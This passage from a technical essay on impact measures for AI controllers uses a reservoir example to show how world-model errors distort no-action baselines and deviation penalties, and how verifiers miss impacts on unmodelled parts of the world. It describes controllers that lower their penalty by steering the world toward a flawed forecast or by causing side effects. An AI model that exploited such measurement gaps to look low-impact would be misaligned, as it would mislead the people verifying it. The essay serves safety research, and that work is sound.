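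Richens and colleagues say that the default should not always be "do nothing". The default is inaction for a bystander with no duty to the patient, but treatment 1 for a doctor whose guidelines require it. They give no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the guideline treatment is the obvious default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient is implicitly comparing it with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default. The objection still applies to a deviation penalty, because its default is fixed in advance and doesn't change with the question being asked.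 For example, if the default is the null action, a controller that takes it while the reservoir overflows has zero deviation by definition.

A default utility avoids this problem, but it requires judging what people are entitled to. Richens and colleagues also argue that a threshold can miss harms. If someone wins the lottery and a thief takes half the money, the winner is still well off, but the thief has harmed them.

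### Default actions in teams of agents

Researchers who train teams of agents need a default action for a different reason. When a whole team receives one reward, an individual agent can't tell how much it contributed. The difference reward, which *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces to Wolpert and Tumer's work in 1999, gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had not acted. In the notation of *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), agent $i$ receives

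$$\Delta R^i = R(s, a) - R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle)$$

Here $a$ is the team's joint action, $a^{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c^i$ is the default action that replaces agent $i$'s own.

"Not acting" can be defined narrowly. The wildfire benchmark replays one step without the agent's fire suppression. Moving towards the fire still earns credit, because the learning algorithm also counts rewards from later steps.

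*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* states that choosing the default action "can be problematic" and describes an alternative called the aristocrat utility. It replaces the single default with an average over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely its current policy is to take each one. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) does the same with predicted returns. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, which also works when actions are continuous.

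These solutions are acceptable for assigning credit because the default doesn't change which action is best. Suppose a team earns 5, 7 or 6 points when one dam releases 0, 1 or 2 cm. The difference rewards are 0, 2 and 1 if the default is 0 cm, and −2, 0 and −1 if it is 1 cm, so releasing 1 cm is best either way. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* cites a general proof that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action doesn't affect the policy gradient, which is the direction in which learning moves the policy.

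A deviation penalty has no such protection. With a default of 0 cm, the stepwise deviations for the same three releases are 0, 1 and 2 cm, so the penalty is lowest for releasing nothing. With a default of 1 cm, they are 1, 0 and 1 cm, so it is lowest for releasing 1 cm. Taking the default from the agent's own behaviour would be worse, because releasing 2 cm a day would count as doing nothing for a controller that had always done so.

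### When people have adapted to the system

The longer a system runs, the harder it is to model what would happen without it. Suppose the reservoir's managers employed three operators before they installed the controller and now employ one, who spends most of the week at another dam. A model of people doing the task could use either staffing level. The old staff might open the gates within an hour, while the present operator might take two days, during which the level would rise by 6 cm.

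People also change their behaviour around a system that is working well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. They use it to show that a safety record of a million miles may stop being valid. The change in driving also affects the no-action baseline, because if the vehicles disappeared tomorrow, the roads would not immediately return to how they were before they arrived.

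Records of the system doing nothing are scarce, and those that exist can be misleading. Suppose technicians switch the reservoir controller off for maintenance only in dry weeks, when inflow raises the level by 0.5 cm a day. A model fitted to those records would predict a level of 105 cm after ten idle days, even during the spring melt, when the true level would be 130 cm. Records from before the controller was installed cover the melt, but they describe a dam with a different outlet and different staff. Deliberate switch-off trials could provide some of the missing data.

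People also respond to a system's silence. Suppose the controller texts the town whenever it predicts a flood. If residents think it is running, they take the absence of a message to mean there will be no flood, and they stay at home. If they know it is off, they check the river themselves. The controller sends nothing in either case, so the two cases look identical in a model that represents only the controller's outputs.

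Bob's crash has the same structure. The standard that Beckers and colleagues describe doesn't require him to pay attention, and the car will alert him if he needs to intervene, so he has reason to take its silence as a sign that all is well. If the car stays silent and does nothing, he hits the obstacle. If the car had never had an automated system, he would have been driving and might have braked in time. Steering into the fence therefore looks like a rescue compared with the null action, but it may look like an injury the system caused compared with the never-deployed baseline.

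Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people through *nondeterminism*. The model lists possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. This avoids a false prediction of what the operator would do, but the baseline can then cover a very wide range. If we know only that the operator would release a constant amount between 0 and 3 cm a day, the baseline level on day 10 could be anywhere from 100 to 130 cm. The water under the real controller is at 120 cm, so the controller's deviation from the baseline could be anything from 0 to 20 cm.

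## How errors in the simulated no-action trajectory become spurious or missed impact

Even if everyone agrees that doing nothing means releasing no water, no gauge can measure how high the reservoir would be today if the controller had released none. The world model has to estimate that level, and the estimate will be wrong by some amount. How the error affects the measured deviation depends on where the level compared with the estimate comes from.

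### The error in each comparison

Let $x_A$ be the true water level with the controller acting and $x_B$ the true level in the no-action trajectory, so the true difference is $D = x_A - x_B$. The model predicts $x_A + e_A$ and $x_B + e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are its errors on the two trajectories.

An observed-against-simulated comparison sets the gauge reading against the model's baseline:

$$x_A - (x_B + e_B) = D - e_B$$

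A simulated-against-simulated comparison takes both levels from the model, as a verifier does when it checks a plan before it runs:

$$(x_A + e_A) - (x_B + e_B) = D + e_A - e_B$$

The deviation is the absolute difference between the value after the action and the simulated no-action value. If the first value is a gauge reading, the whole baseline error enters the deviation, but if the model simulates both values, any error they share cancels.

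The reservoir model has an inflow of 2 cm a day, but the true inflow is 3 cm. For day 10, it predicts a no-action level of 120 cm instead of the true 130 cm, so $e_B = -10$. It predicts 110 cm with the controller that releases 1 cm a day, but the gauge reads 120 cm, so $e_A = -10$ as well.

| Release per day | True impact on day 10 | Observed against simulated | Simulated against simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
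| 0 cm (idle) | 0 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 cm (the real controller) | 10 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |

The simulated-against-simulated column is correct in every row because the model omits the same snowmelt from both trajectories. The observed-against-simulated column is wrong in every row, showing 10 cm of spurious impact for the idle controller and none of the real controller's 10 cm. If this column were used to enforce a deviation budget of 8 cm, idling would exceed the budget and releasing water would not.

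### Interference returns

After $t$ days the observed and simulated levels differ by $|1 - u|\,t$, which is zero when the release $u$ equals the centimetre a day that the forecast omits. Over ten days the idle controller loses $55\beta$ points, while the real controller, which releases that centimetre, loses nothing. The controller therefore does better by making the reservoir match the forecast than by leaving it alone, so the penalty again encourages the interference that this baseline was supposed to prevent.

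If the true inflow is $n$ and the model's inflow is $\hat n$, the deviation is $|n - \hat n - u|\,t$. Setting $\hat n = 0$ gives $|n - u|\,t$, the formula for the starting-state baseline. The starting-state baseline therefore behaves like an inaction baseline from a model that predicts no change. A better forecast reduces the incentive to interfere but doesn't remove it. The stepwise baseline has the same flaw. If the model starts from yesterday's gauge reading and adds 2 cm, the deviation is $|1 - u|$ every day, and idling again incurs a larger penalty than releasing 1 cm.

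The effect of a baseline error depends on its direction. Suppose the model overestimates the inflow at 4 cm a day. The baseline on day 10 is then 140 cm, so the idle controller has a deviation of 10 cm and the real one 20 cm. Both readings are 10 cm too high, but idling still has the lower one, and a controller that can't add water can't reduce its deviation by interfering. A controller with a pump could, so it would start filling the reservoir. In general, the comparison understates the impact exactly when $e_B$ lies between 0 and $2D$, that is, when the model's error pushes the baseline towards the state the system has produced. Outside that range, the comparison overstates the impact.

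Krakovna and colleagues found no interference with either inaction baseline, but their perfect model made $e_B$ zero throughout.

### When the errors don't cancel

Taking both trajectories from the model protects only against errors that affect them equally. Suppose snowmelt doubles what the valve releases, so the command for 1 cm a day lets out 2 cm. The real level on day 10 is $100 + 10 \times (3 - 2) = 110$ cm instead of 130 cm, so the true impact is 20 cm. The model still compares 110 cm with 120 cm and gives 10 cm, half the true impact.

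This case is hard to notice because the missing inflow and the missing release offset each other. The model predicted 110 cm for the plan, the gauge reads 110 cm, and the two agree on every earlier day as well. An engineer who checked the model's forecasts against the gauge would find no error. The observed-against-simulated comparison doesn't reveal the problem either, since it also measures 110 cm against 120 cm.

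The model needs to get the *effect* of an action right, which is a separate skill from predicting the outcome. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a metric for this. The method takes a sequence of actions, changes the first one, and runs both sequences in a reference simulator and in the learned model. It then compares the true difference between the two runs with the predicted one, so the score depends on $e_A - e_B$ and not on either error alone. Because these models work with compressed internal states, the method also reports how much error comes from translating those states back into physical quantities.

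### How errors grow

The reservoir model's error grows by 1 cm a day because nothing in the reservoir reacts to the water level. In many systems something does. Suppose that each day multiplies any existing difference between two levels by $L$. If a tenth of any extra water leaks away each day, $L = 0.9$. If extra water melts snow along the banks and brings in another tenth, $L = 1.1$. With a fresh error of 1 cm a day, the baseline error follows $e_{k+1} = L e_k + 1$, and after $n$ days it is

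$$1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1} = \frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a general upper bound. If a model's one-step error is at most $\epsilon$, and the true dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$ per step, then the error after $n$ steps from a shared starting state is at most $\epsilon(1 + L + \cdots + L^{n-1})$. An omitted inflow reaches this bound because it adds error in the same direction every day, while errors that vary in sign partly cancel.

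The stepwise baseline avoids this growth as long as someone measures the state. Each day's comparison starts from a new gauge reading, so it adds only 1 cm of error.

| Daily multiplier $L$ | Inaction baseline's error after 10 days | After 50 days | Sum of stepwise errors after 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 50 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | about 1,164 cm | 50 cm |

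For $L = 0.9$ the inaction baseline's error never exceeds 10 cm, because old errors decay in the reservoir as fast as the model adds new ones. The stepwise baseline's errors keep accumulating because they are summed without decay. The inaction baseline is therefore more accurate where the environment damps disturbances, and the stepwise baseline where it amplifies them.

These figures apply to a hard limit on the latest inaction reading or on the stepwise running total. A penalty on the inaction deviation subtracts points every day, so its errors also add up, reaching about $410\beta$ points over 50 days for $L = 0.9$ and $1{,}275\beta$ for $L = 1$. These raw totals aren't directly comparable with the stepwise figure of $50\beta$, because the true inaction penalties are larger too and a designer would presumably use a smaller $\beta$.

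The effect of a real release is also multiplied by $L$ each day. A controller that releases 1 cm every day therefore has a true impact exactly as large as the error, whatever $L$ is. If it releases 1 cm only on the first day, the true effect on the level by day 50 is about 107 cm for $L = 1.1$, against an error of 1,164 cm. For $L = 0.9$, the effect is less than a hundredth of a centimetre, against an error of 9.9 cm. An inaction baseline computed this way is almost useless for measuring the effect of that single release.

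The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* also requires the one-step error to stay below $\epsilon$ in every state that the simulation visits, including water levels that the real reservoir has never reached. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), long simulations can magnify small one-step errors very quickly if the dynamics don't shrink differences between trajectories. The remedies listed in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) include methods that periodically return a long simulation to observed evidence. These methods don't work for the inaction baseline, because there are no observations of the world in which the controller never acted.

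Experiments with learned models show the same gap between simulations that restart and simulations that keep running. *SkyJEPA* (2026) tests models that predict the flight of small four-rotor aircraft, comparing a model's error when it runs on its own predictions with its error when it receives the true state at every step. For one model, running on its own predictions more than doubled the error by the end, although the two errors can be similar over the first few steps. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on simulations of one to five steps suffered from severe compounding errors when the simulations grew longer. Using a diffusion model to predict the whole sequence at once largely avoided the problem. A designer could compute an inaction baseline that way, though the model would still need to learn from examples of long idle periods.

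### Errors in values

Attainable utility and relative reachability compare what the system could achieve from two states, so they depend on values, which sum up many future steps. A well-known result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong such values can be. Take a model whose transition probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_m$ in any state, and whose rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_r$. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then up to constant factors the error in the value of any fixed policy is at most

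$$\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses the square in the second term. For $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in the rewards is multiplied by 100 and an error in the transitions by 10,000. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for a fixed number of steps, with transition errors adding up quadratically and reward errors linearly. The reservoir penalty also grows quadratically. The idle controller's spurious deviation grows by 1 cm a day, so the daily penalties add up to $\beta\, n(n+1)/2$ after $n$ days.

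The standard simulation lemma gives a loose bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces it with one that rises less than proportionally with the transition error, and shows that the new bound is tight, including its constants. But both results bound the error in a single value. A deviation measure subtracts two values computed from the same model, and the bounds don't account for errors that cancel. They can therefore greatly overstate the error in the deviation when the model omits snow from both sides of the subtraction.

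A second version of the lemma in the survey suits the baseline problem better. It splits the error into the model's bias on its training data and the difference between the policy that collected those data and the policy being evaluated. For a no-action trajectory, the policy being evaluated is to do nothing. A controller that releases water every day collects data under a very different policy, so even a model that fits those data closely may give inaccurate values for doing nothing.

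### Checking a whole plan in advance

A verifier that approves a ten-day plan on day 0 has no gauge readings for days 1 to 10, so the stepwise baseline has to start each comparison from a level the model predicted rather than a measured one. In the simple reservoir, the stepwise deviation is still 1 cm a day, because both sides of each comparison start from the same wrong level and differ only by the release.

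Omitting the snow from the model does harm when the effect of an action depends on the state. Suppose the gate releases 1 cm a day while the water is below 115 cm and 2 cm a day above that, because of the higher pressure, and the model includes this rule. In reality, the level reaches 116 cm on day 8, so the gate releases 2 cm on days 9 and 10. The final level is 118 cm and the true impact is 12 cm. In the model, the level never exceeds 110 cm, so the verifier predicts ten releases of 1 cm and an impact of 10 cm. A check that ran the model one day at a time from the latest gauge reading, once with the release and once without, would give eight deviations of 1 cm and two of 2 cm, for the correct total of 12 cm.

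Rollouts, the simulations that continue after the latest action to catch delayed effects, carry an initial error forward. Suppose the gauge has just shown the idle reservoir 1 cm above the model's baseline. Both rollouts now run in the model, which multiplies the difference by $L$ each day, and later inflow errors cancel. Under the weighted average of Krakovna and colleagues with $\gamma = 0.99$, the spurious centimetre counts as about 0.09 cm for $L = 0.9$ and as 1 cm for $L = 1$. For $L = 1.1$ the sum diverges because the difference grows faster than the weights shrink, whereas Turner and colleagues' rollout of up to nine steps would increase the difference to at most 2.4 cm. Rollouts scale real effects by the same factors, so they don't make the error larger relative to those effects, but they make a fixed deviation budget hard to set.

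Planning can also turn model errors that average zero into a consistent underestimate of impact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how world models fail, point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose three gates could each deliver the water the task needs, each with a true impact of 10 cm, but the model's errors produce estimates of 6, 10 and 14 cm. A planner that minimises deviation picks the gate with the 6 cm estimate every time. With more gates to choose from, it would usually pick one with an even larger underestimate.

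### Random disturbances

Even a model that is right on average can produce spurious impact. Suppose the real inflow is 2 cm on half of the days and 4 cm on the other half, at random. The best single forecast is 3 cm. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model trained to minimise squared error ends up predicting the average next state. The remaining error equals the typical distance of the real outcome from that average, and further training can't remove it.

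When one side of the comparison is a gauge reading, an idle controller now has a stepwise deviation of 1 cm every day, because the level always ends up 1 cm above or below the forecast. Its deviation from the inaction baseline averages about 2.5 cm after ten days and 8 cm after a hundred. The daily forecast errors average zero, but each deviation is measured as an absolute value, so positive and negative deviations don't cancel when averaged.

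Noise also hides real impact. A controller that releases 1 cm a day ends up level with the forecast on wet days and 2 cm below it on dry ones. Its stepwise deviation averages 1 cm, the same as the idle controller's, so the release adds nothing to the expected penalty. The same is true of any smaller release. Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value would avoid this, because the average for a release of $u$ cm a day is then $1 + u^2$. The noise adds only a constant, and the penalty still grows with the release.

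Simulating both trajectories doesn't help if each run draws its own weather. Two independent idle runs differ by about 3.5 cm on average after ten days, although nobody did anything in either. The variance of the difference between two runs $A$ and $B$ shows what is missing:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

Each ten-day level has a variance of 10. Independent runs have no covariance, so the difference between their levels has a variance of 20. Paired simulation gives both runs the same wet and dry days, which raises the covariance to 10 and reduces the variance of the difference to zero. An idle plan then has a deviation of exactly 0, and a release of 1 cm a day has a deviation of exactly 10 cm. Statisticians call this pairing the method of common random numbers.

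Two runs that start from the same random seed can still get different chance events, even ones the action doesn't affect. A simulator usually draws from a single stream of random numbers, and an action can change how many numbers the simulation uses. Suppose the reservoir simulator draws one number for each day's rain and another each time the gate opens, to decide whether it sticks. By the second day, the run with releases has used two numbers and the idle run only one, so their weather differs from then on. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) gives an example with vaccines. Once vaccination changes who catches the disease, later infections, recoveries and contacts all receive different numbers, even those with no connection to the vaccine. Tying each number to a named event, such as "rain on day 2", fixes this because the event gets the same number in both runs. *Noise-free comparison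 of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) applies the idea to disease models and reports that it completely removes the noise from mismatched random numbers.

Pairing doesn't always reduce variance and may increase it. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), the only way to find out how pairing affects a given model's variance, and by how much, is to repeat the runs without pairing.

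A paired simulation also counts chaotic effects, such as a small disturbance that grows until it changes the weather. Naiff and Goel argue that a measure of impact should include only predictable effects. Comparing average outcomes across many runs with and without the action would exclude chaotic effects, but it would also let opposite effects cancel. For example, a plan that raises the water level by 10 cm in wet years and lowers it by 10 cm in dry years has no effect on the average.

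### What factual data cannot show

A simulator can be programmed to give both runs the same weather, but the real reservoir goes through that weather only once. The gauge shows the water level with the controller running, while the baseline requires the level the same weather would have produced without the controller. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues left open the question of how to determine this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a partial answer, beginning with a proof that data on what happened can't answer the question alone.

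Suppose that, in long records, a reservoir's ten-day levels are spread evenly between 110 and 130 cm when the controller runs, and evenly between 120 and 140 cm when it idles. Today the controller is running and the gauge reads 112 cm. If weather that leaves the water low when the controller runs also leaves it low when the controller idles, the no-action level is 122 cm and the impact is 10 cm. If the same weather instead leaves the water high when the controller idles, the no-action level is 138 cm and the impact is 26 cm. Physics makes the second case implausible, but both cases would produce the same records, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of data on single outcomes.

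A model that generates random outcomes also has this problem. It might infer the hidden noise behind today's reading and reuse that noise for the null action. However, relabelling the noise separately for each action changes the counterfactuals without changing any factual prediction. The proof covers models that fit the factual distribution perfectly, so a larger network or a longer record doesn't help. Determining the counterfactuals requires either an assumption about how the disturbance enters or data on both actions under the same disturbance.

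### Reusing the surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* gets around the gap with a simple correction. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be the model's average prediction for action $a$ in state $s$. If the system took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the estimate for another action $a'$ is

$$\hat y(a') = y + \mu(s, a') - \mu(s, a)$$

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the disturbance, and the model supplies only the effect of switching actions. For the reservoir on day 10, the estimated no-action level is $120 + 120 - 110 = 130$ cm, which is the true level even though the model does not include snow.

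If the deviation measure is the difference between two levels, the correction does not affect a comparison of two simulated trajectories, because it raises both levels equally and the difference stays 10 cm. The correction helps when the measure depends on the level itself. If water above 125 cm floods a village, the model's uncorrected levels of 110 cm with the controller acting and 120 cm without it miss the flood that the controller prevented. The corrected levels of 120 and 130 cm show it.

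The accuracy of the correction depends only on the *interaction* between the action and the disturbance, meaning how much the effect of changing the action varies with the disturbance that occurred. If the average predictions are exact, the mean squared error equals the variance of that effect. Suppose a command to release 1 cm a day actually releases 1 cm a day in half of all ten-day periods and 2 cm a day in the other half. The average effect over ten days is 15 cm, but the true effect is either 10 or 20 cm, so the estimate is always wrong by 5 cm. A hidden disturbance that only adds to the outcome causes no error, however large it is. For example, inflow could vary between 2 and 20 cm a day without affecting the estimate, because it adds the same amount of water whether or not the gate is open.

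A theorem puts a limit on the error when the interaction is small but not zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y(a') - y(a')\|^2 \leq K^2\, \|a' - a\|^2\, \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Here $y(a')$ is the true outcome of the alternative, $\varepsilon$ is the disturbance, and $K$ is the most that a unit of disturbance can change the effect of a unit of action. A learned model adds only the difference between its errors for the two actions, which is again $e_A - e_B$.

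In physical systems, $K$ is often small over short periods. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and the current, each can alter the other's effect only by first moving the boat. Over a step of length $h$, the typical error is then at most proportional to $h^2$. The share of the disturbance's variance that the method leaves unexplained also shrinks with $h^2$, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. A matching lower bound shows that no method using the same information can achieve a better rate in every such system.

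### Where the correction works

*Counterfactual World Models* uses rendered simulations of robots and vehicles, in which the experimenters can replay the same hidden disturbance under another action. They trained models on ordinary, unpaired transitions, then scored predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true counterfactuals that a prediction explains. In four simulations, including a robot hand and a ball on a string, the uncorrected models scored 38–46% and the corrected ones 86–96%. A predictor that knew the simulator fully but not the outcome scored about 50%. Giving the model the outcome of a different event, with a different disturbance, lowered the score to between −15% and 6%, so the gain came from the disturbance in the observed event. A fifth simulation, an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times more data to reach 90–94%.

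The correction's failures closely match the theory. In a physical check without learned models, the experimenters gradually changed a fault from one that adds to the command into one that multiplies it. They measured the ratio of the correction's error to the error of a perfect predictor that ignores the outcome. The predicted ratios were 0 for an additive fault, 0.5 for a half-and-half fault and 2 for a fully multiplicative one. The measured ratios on the robot hand were 0.50 and 2.01 for the last two. With a fully multiplicative fault, learned models scored at most 11% with the correction and 41–42% without it. The correction also failed when contacts were involved, for example when the disturbance determined whether a pusher touched a block.

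In the reservoir example, omitted snowmelt that flows into the reservoir only adds to the water level, so both the correction and the simulated-against-simulated comparison handle it. If the snowmelt instead doubles the valve's release, it multiplies the effect of the command, and both methods fail. Water pouring over the top of the dam would resemble a contact, because an extra centimetre of inflow no longer raises the level. A designer therefore needs to know whether an omitted disturbance changes the effects of the system's actions, more than how large it is.

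If ordinary records show that levels vary more when the gate opens wider, the disturbance probably multiplies the command. The interaction may still be large without that pattern, as in the reversed-weather example, where the spread of levels is identical with and without the controller.

The model also has to learn the action's effect correctly from past data, and this fails if whoever chose the actions used information the model lacks. Suppose human operators released 1 cm on days when they saw snow melting and the inflow was 3 cm, and released nothing on days when the inflow was 2 cm. The level rose by 2 cm either way. A model that fits these records perfectly will predict that opening the gate has no effect, so any release has a simulated deviation of zero.

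The method covers one transition at a time and does not chain its estimates over a long horizon. That suits the stepwise baseline, which involves a single skipped action. It helps less with an inaction baseline fifty steps long, unless the effects simply add, as they do in the plain reservoir. A surprise from an earlier step can still be useful when the disturbance persists. In tests over three consecutive steps, reusing the earlier surprise raised success at reaching a goal from 4–25% to 11–51% under a lasting fault, but made little difference when each step brought a new disturbance. Snow that melts at the same rate for weeks is a lasting fault, so a controller that detected the extra centimetre on Monday could correct Tuesday's baseline.

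### Editing what happened

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models that take a whole observed trajectory and predict how it would change under different actions with the same underlying randomness. They compare this to editing a picture instead of painting a new one. An editing model can copy the weather, for example, from the record and learn only what the action changes, whereas an ordinary world model also has to learn how the weather behaves.

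They prove that learning the editing model can be easier than learning an ordinary model. Given pairs of outcomes that share the same randomness, the editing model's expected error falls in proportion to one over the number of pairs, however complicated the randomness is. In the worst case, an ordinary model's error is at least as large as the error in estimating the distribution of the randomness. The editing model is guaranteed to do better if the randomness moves the next state much further than the action can. With a thousand candidate models, this guarantee requires the randomness to matter about 39 times as much as the action at the first step, and more at later steps. This is a sufficient condition, so the editing model may also do better at much lower ratios.

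Paired outcomes rarely exist outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues therefore also convert an ordinary model into an editing one, by inferring the noise that would have produced the observed outcome and rerunning the model with that noise and a different action. If the model is wrong only about how often each kind of noise occurs, the counterfactual is still exact. For example, if a reservoir model allows for any inflow but predicts 2 cm on average, the gauge reading would still imply an inflow of 3 cm, and rerunning the model with that inflow would give a no-action level of 130 cm.

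The result is "exact" only in the sense that it is right for *some* causal model that fits the observed probabilities, and the reversed-weather example shows that several can fit. Kim and colleagues can accept this because they use counterfactual outcomes as a reference for judging an agent's choices during training. They prove that the choice among causal models consistent with the observed probabilities affects only how noisy the learning signal is, not its average. That choice can, however, change the average deviation that a deviation penalty measures. In the reservoir example, it is 10 cm with ordinary weather and 12.5 cm with reversed weather, even though the records are identical.

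The gain from their method also depends on interaction. They split the variation in an agent's reward into luck, which is the same whatever the agent does, and interaction, which is the part where luck changes the effect of an action. With groups of four trajectories, the theory guarantees a less noisy learning signal than independent simulations if the standard deviation of luck is at least 3.8 times that of the interaction.

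In a simple guessing game with hidden noise, editing models became easier to learn than ordinary ones as the noise increased. Kim and colleagues ran a more realistic test in the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. They trained an image-generating model on unpaired play and converted it into an editing model. When they used it to predict what would have happened after a different move, it reproduced the obstacles with about a quarter of the ordinary model's pixel error. Agents trained with the converted model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average over fifteen runs, against 7.9% with the ordinary model, but the ordinary model's results varied so widely between runs that the averages don't reliably show the size of the gain. The game also suits the method unusually well, because the obstacles appear at random whatever the dinosaur does.

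## What a verifier can conclude when the model leaves out most of the world

The reservoir model has no variable for the wetland below the dam. When a verifier simulates the controller's plan and the no-action trajectory, the wetland appears in neither, so its calculated deviation is zero under all three baselines and every deviation measure, however badly the released water damages it. With a gauge in the wetland, engineers could use the first reading as a starting-state baseline and compare today's reading with it. They still couldn't use either inaction baseline, because both require a simulated wetland to compare the reading with.

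Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that penalties on deviation or on lost attainable utility all assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviation. These penalties don't apply directly where the representation differs from the environment, which happens often because many representations include only the features relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish a model that is sufficient for a task from one that is sufficient for safety. Suppose the reservoir has the same level and inflow in two different springs, but the wetland is dry in the first and waterlogged in the second. The model correctly predicts the same water levels for both, yet a release that helps the wetland in the first spring could drown it in the second.

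### Three kinds of omission

The controller changes the wetland, but the wetland has no effect on the reservoir. Leaving the wetland out of the model therefore hides that impact without changing the model's predictions. If the model has the right inflow, its predictions match the gauge readings every day, and nobody has a reason to suspect that something is missing.

Snow, by contrast, changes the water level without any action by the controller, so it makes the starting-state baseline misleading whether or not the model includes snow. If the model leaves snow out, the inaction and stepwise baselines are also misleading when engineers compare a gauge reading with a simulated baseline. When the verifier simulates both trajectories, the same error appears in each and cancels, provided that the snowmelt only adds water.

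Some omitted variables respond to the controller and then act back on the reservoir. Suppose the released water soaks the ground at the foot of the dam, and as a result another 0.5 cm a day seeps out of the reservoir. To isolate this effect, give the model the correct inflow of 3 cm a day. The real level on day 10 is $100 + 10 \times (3 - 1 - 0.5) = 115$ cm, against 130 cm without the controller, so the true impact is 15 cm. The baselines handle the leak very differently:

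- The deviation from the starting state falls from 20 cm to 15 cm because of the leak, so the penalty rewards the controller for causing it.
- With the inaction baseline, a verifier that simulates both trajectories compares 120 cm with 130 cm and misses 5 cm of the impact. A gauge reading set against the simulated baseline gives the correct 15 cm. There is no leak in the no-action trajectory, so the model can predict that trajectory without a variable for it.
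- With the stepwise baseline, the gauge comparison gives 1.5 cm a day, which adds up to the correct 15 cm, but only by luck. Once the ground is wet, skipping one release doesn't dry it, so a correct one-step baseline would include the leak from the second day on. Adding the leak to the model would *lower* the total to 10.5 cm, unless the designer also ran rollouts.

Improving the model therefore doesn't always improve the measurement; it depends on which part is improved. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies planners that ignore some possible outcomes of their actions to save computing time. It defines side effects as possible outcomes that the reduced model leaves out and that a person has marked as risky places to stop and replan. It finds that adding detail to the states that lead to the risky ones is more useful than adding detail to the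 risky states themselves. For the reservoir, a detailed model of a flooded wetland is of little use if the planner can't predict that opening the gate will send water there. The definition also requires a full model to compare with the reduced one, and nobody has a full model of a river valley.

A designer can at least list suspected effects, although this leaves out any that nobody thinks of. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the designer note effects that an action *might* have, and treats the incomplete model as a set of complete models, one for each combination of these effects. Ten possible effects therefore give 1,024 models. If the designer lists flooding the wetland as a possible effect of a release, the release causes a flood in half of the models, and a planner can look for plans that work in as many models as possible.

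Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two ways to avoid a side effect that the model doesn't represent, both of which start only after someone has noticed the damage. In the first, an outside authority gives feedback, and the system may need to observe only the conditions that trigger the effect. For example, an ecologist could penalise large releases after rain, and the controller could learn to avoid them without modelling the wetland. In one version, the system minimises the learned penalty but may give up only a fixed amount of task reward to do so. The researchers consider this version unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it prioritises the task. The second is environment shaping, in which a person makes small changes to the surroundings and the system stays unaware of the problem. Here that might mean digging a channel to carry the water around the wetland.

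### Shared and separate disturbances

The world model in guaranteed safe AI may return a set of possibilities instead of a single prediction, so the reservoir model doesn't have to be right about snow. Suppose it specifies only a constant inflow of between 1 and 4 cm a day. The real inflow of 3 cm lies in that range, so anything the verifier proves about the level for the whole range should also hold for the real reservoir.

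What it can prove depends on whether the two trajectories must have the same inflow. Let the inflow be $n_A$ with the controller running and $n_B$ in the no-action trajectory. The deviation on day 10 is

$$d = |(100 + 10(n_A - 1)) - (100 + 10 n_B)| = 10\,|n_A - n_B - 1|$$

| Assumption about the inflow | Worst case, controller releasing 1 cm a day | Worst case, idle controller |
|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory may have its own | 40 cm | 30 cm |
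| Both trajectories share one | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Shared, but releasing water may shift it by up to 0.5 cm a day | 15 cm | 0 cm |

If the inflow can differ between the controller's run and the baseline, the worst case for the controller is 1 cm a day during its run and 4 cm a day in the baseline. With a budget of 20 cm, the verifier then rejects every plan, including doing nothing, because it is comparing a dry spring with a wet one.

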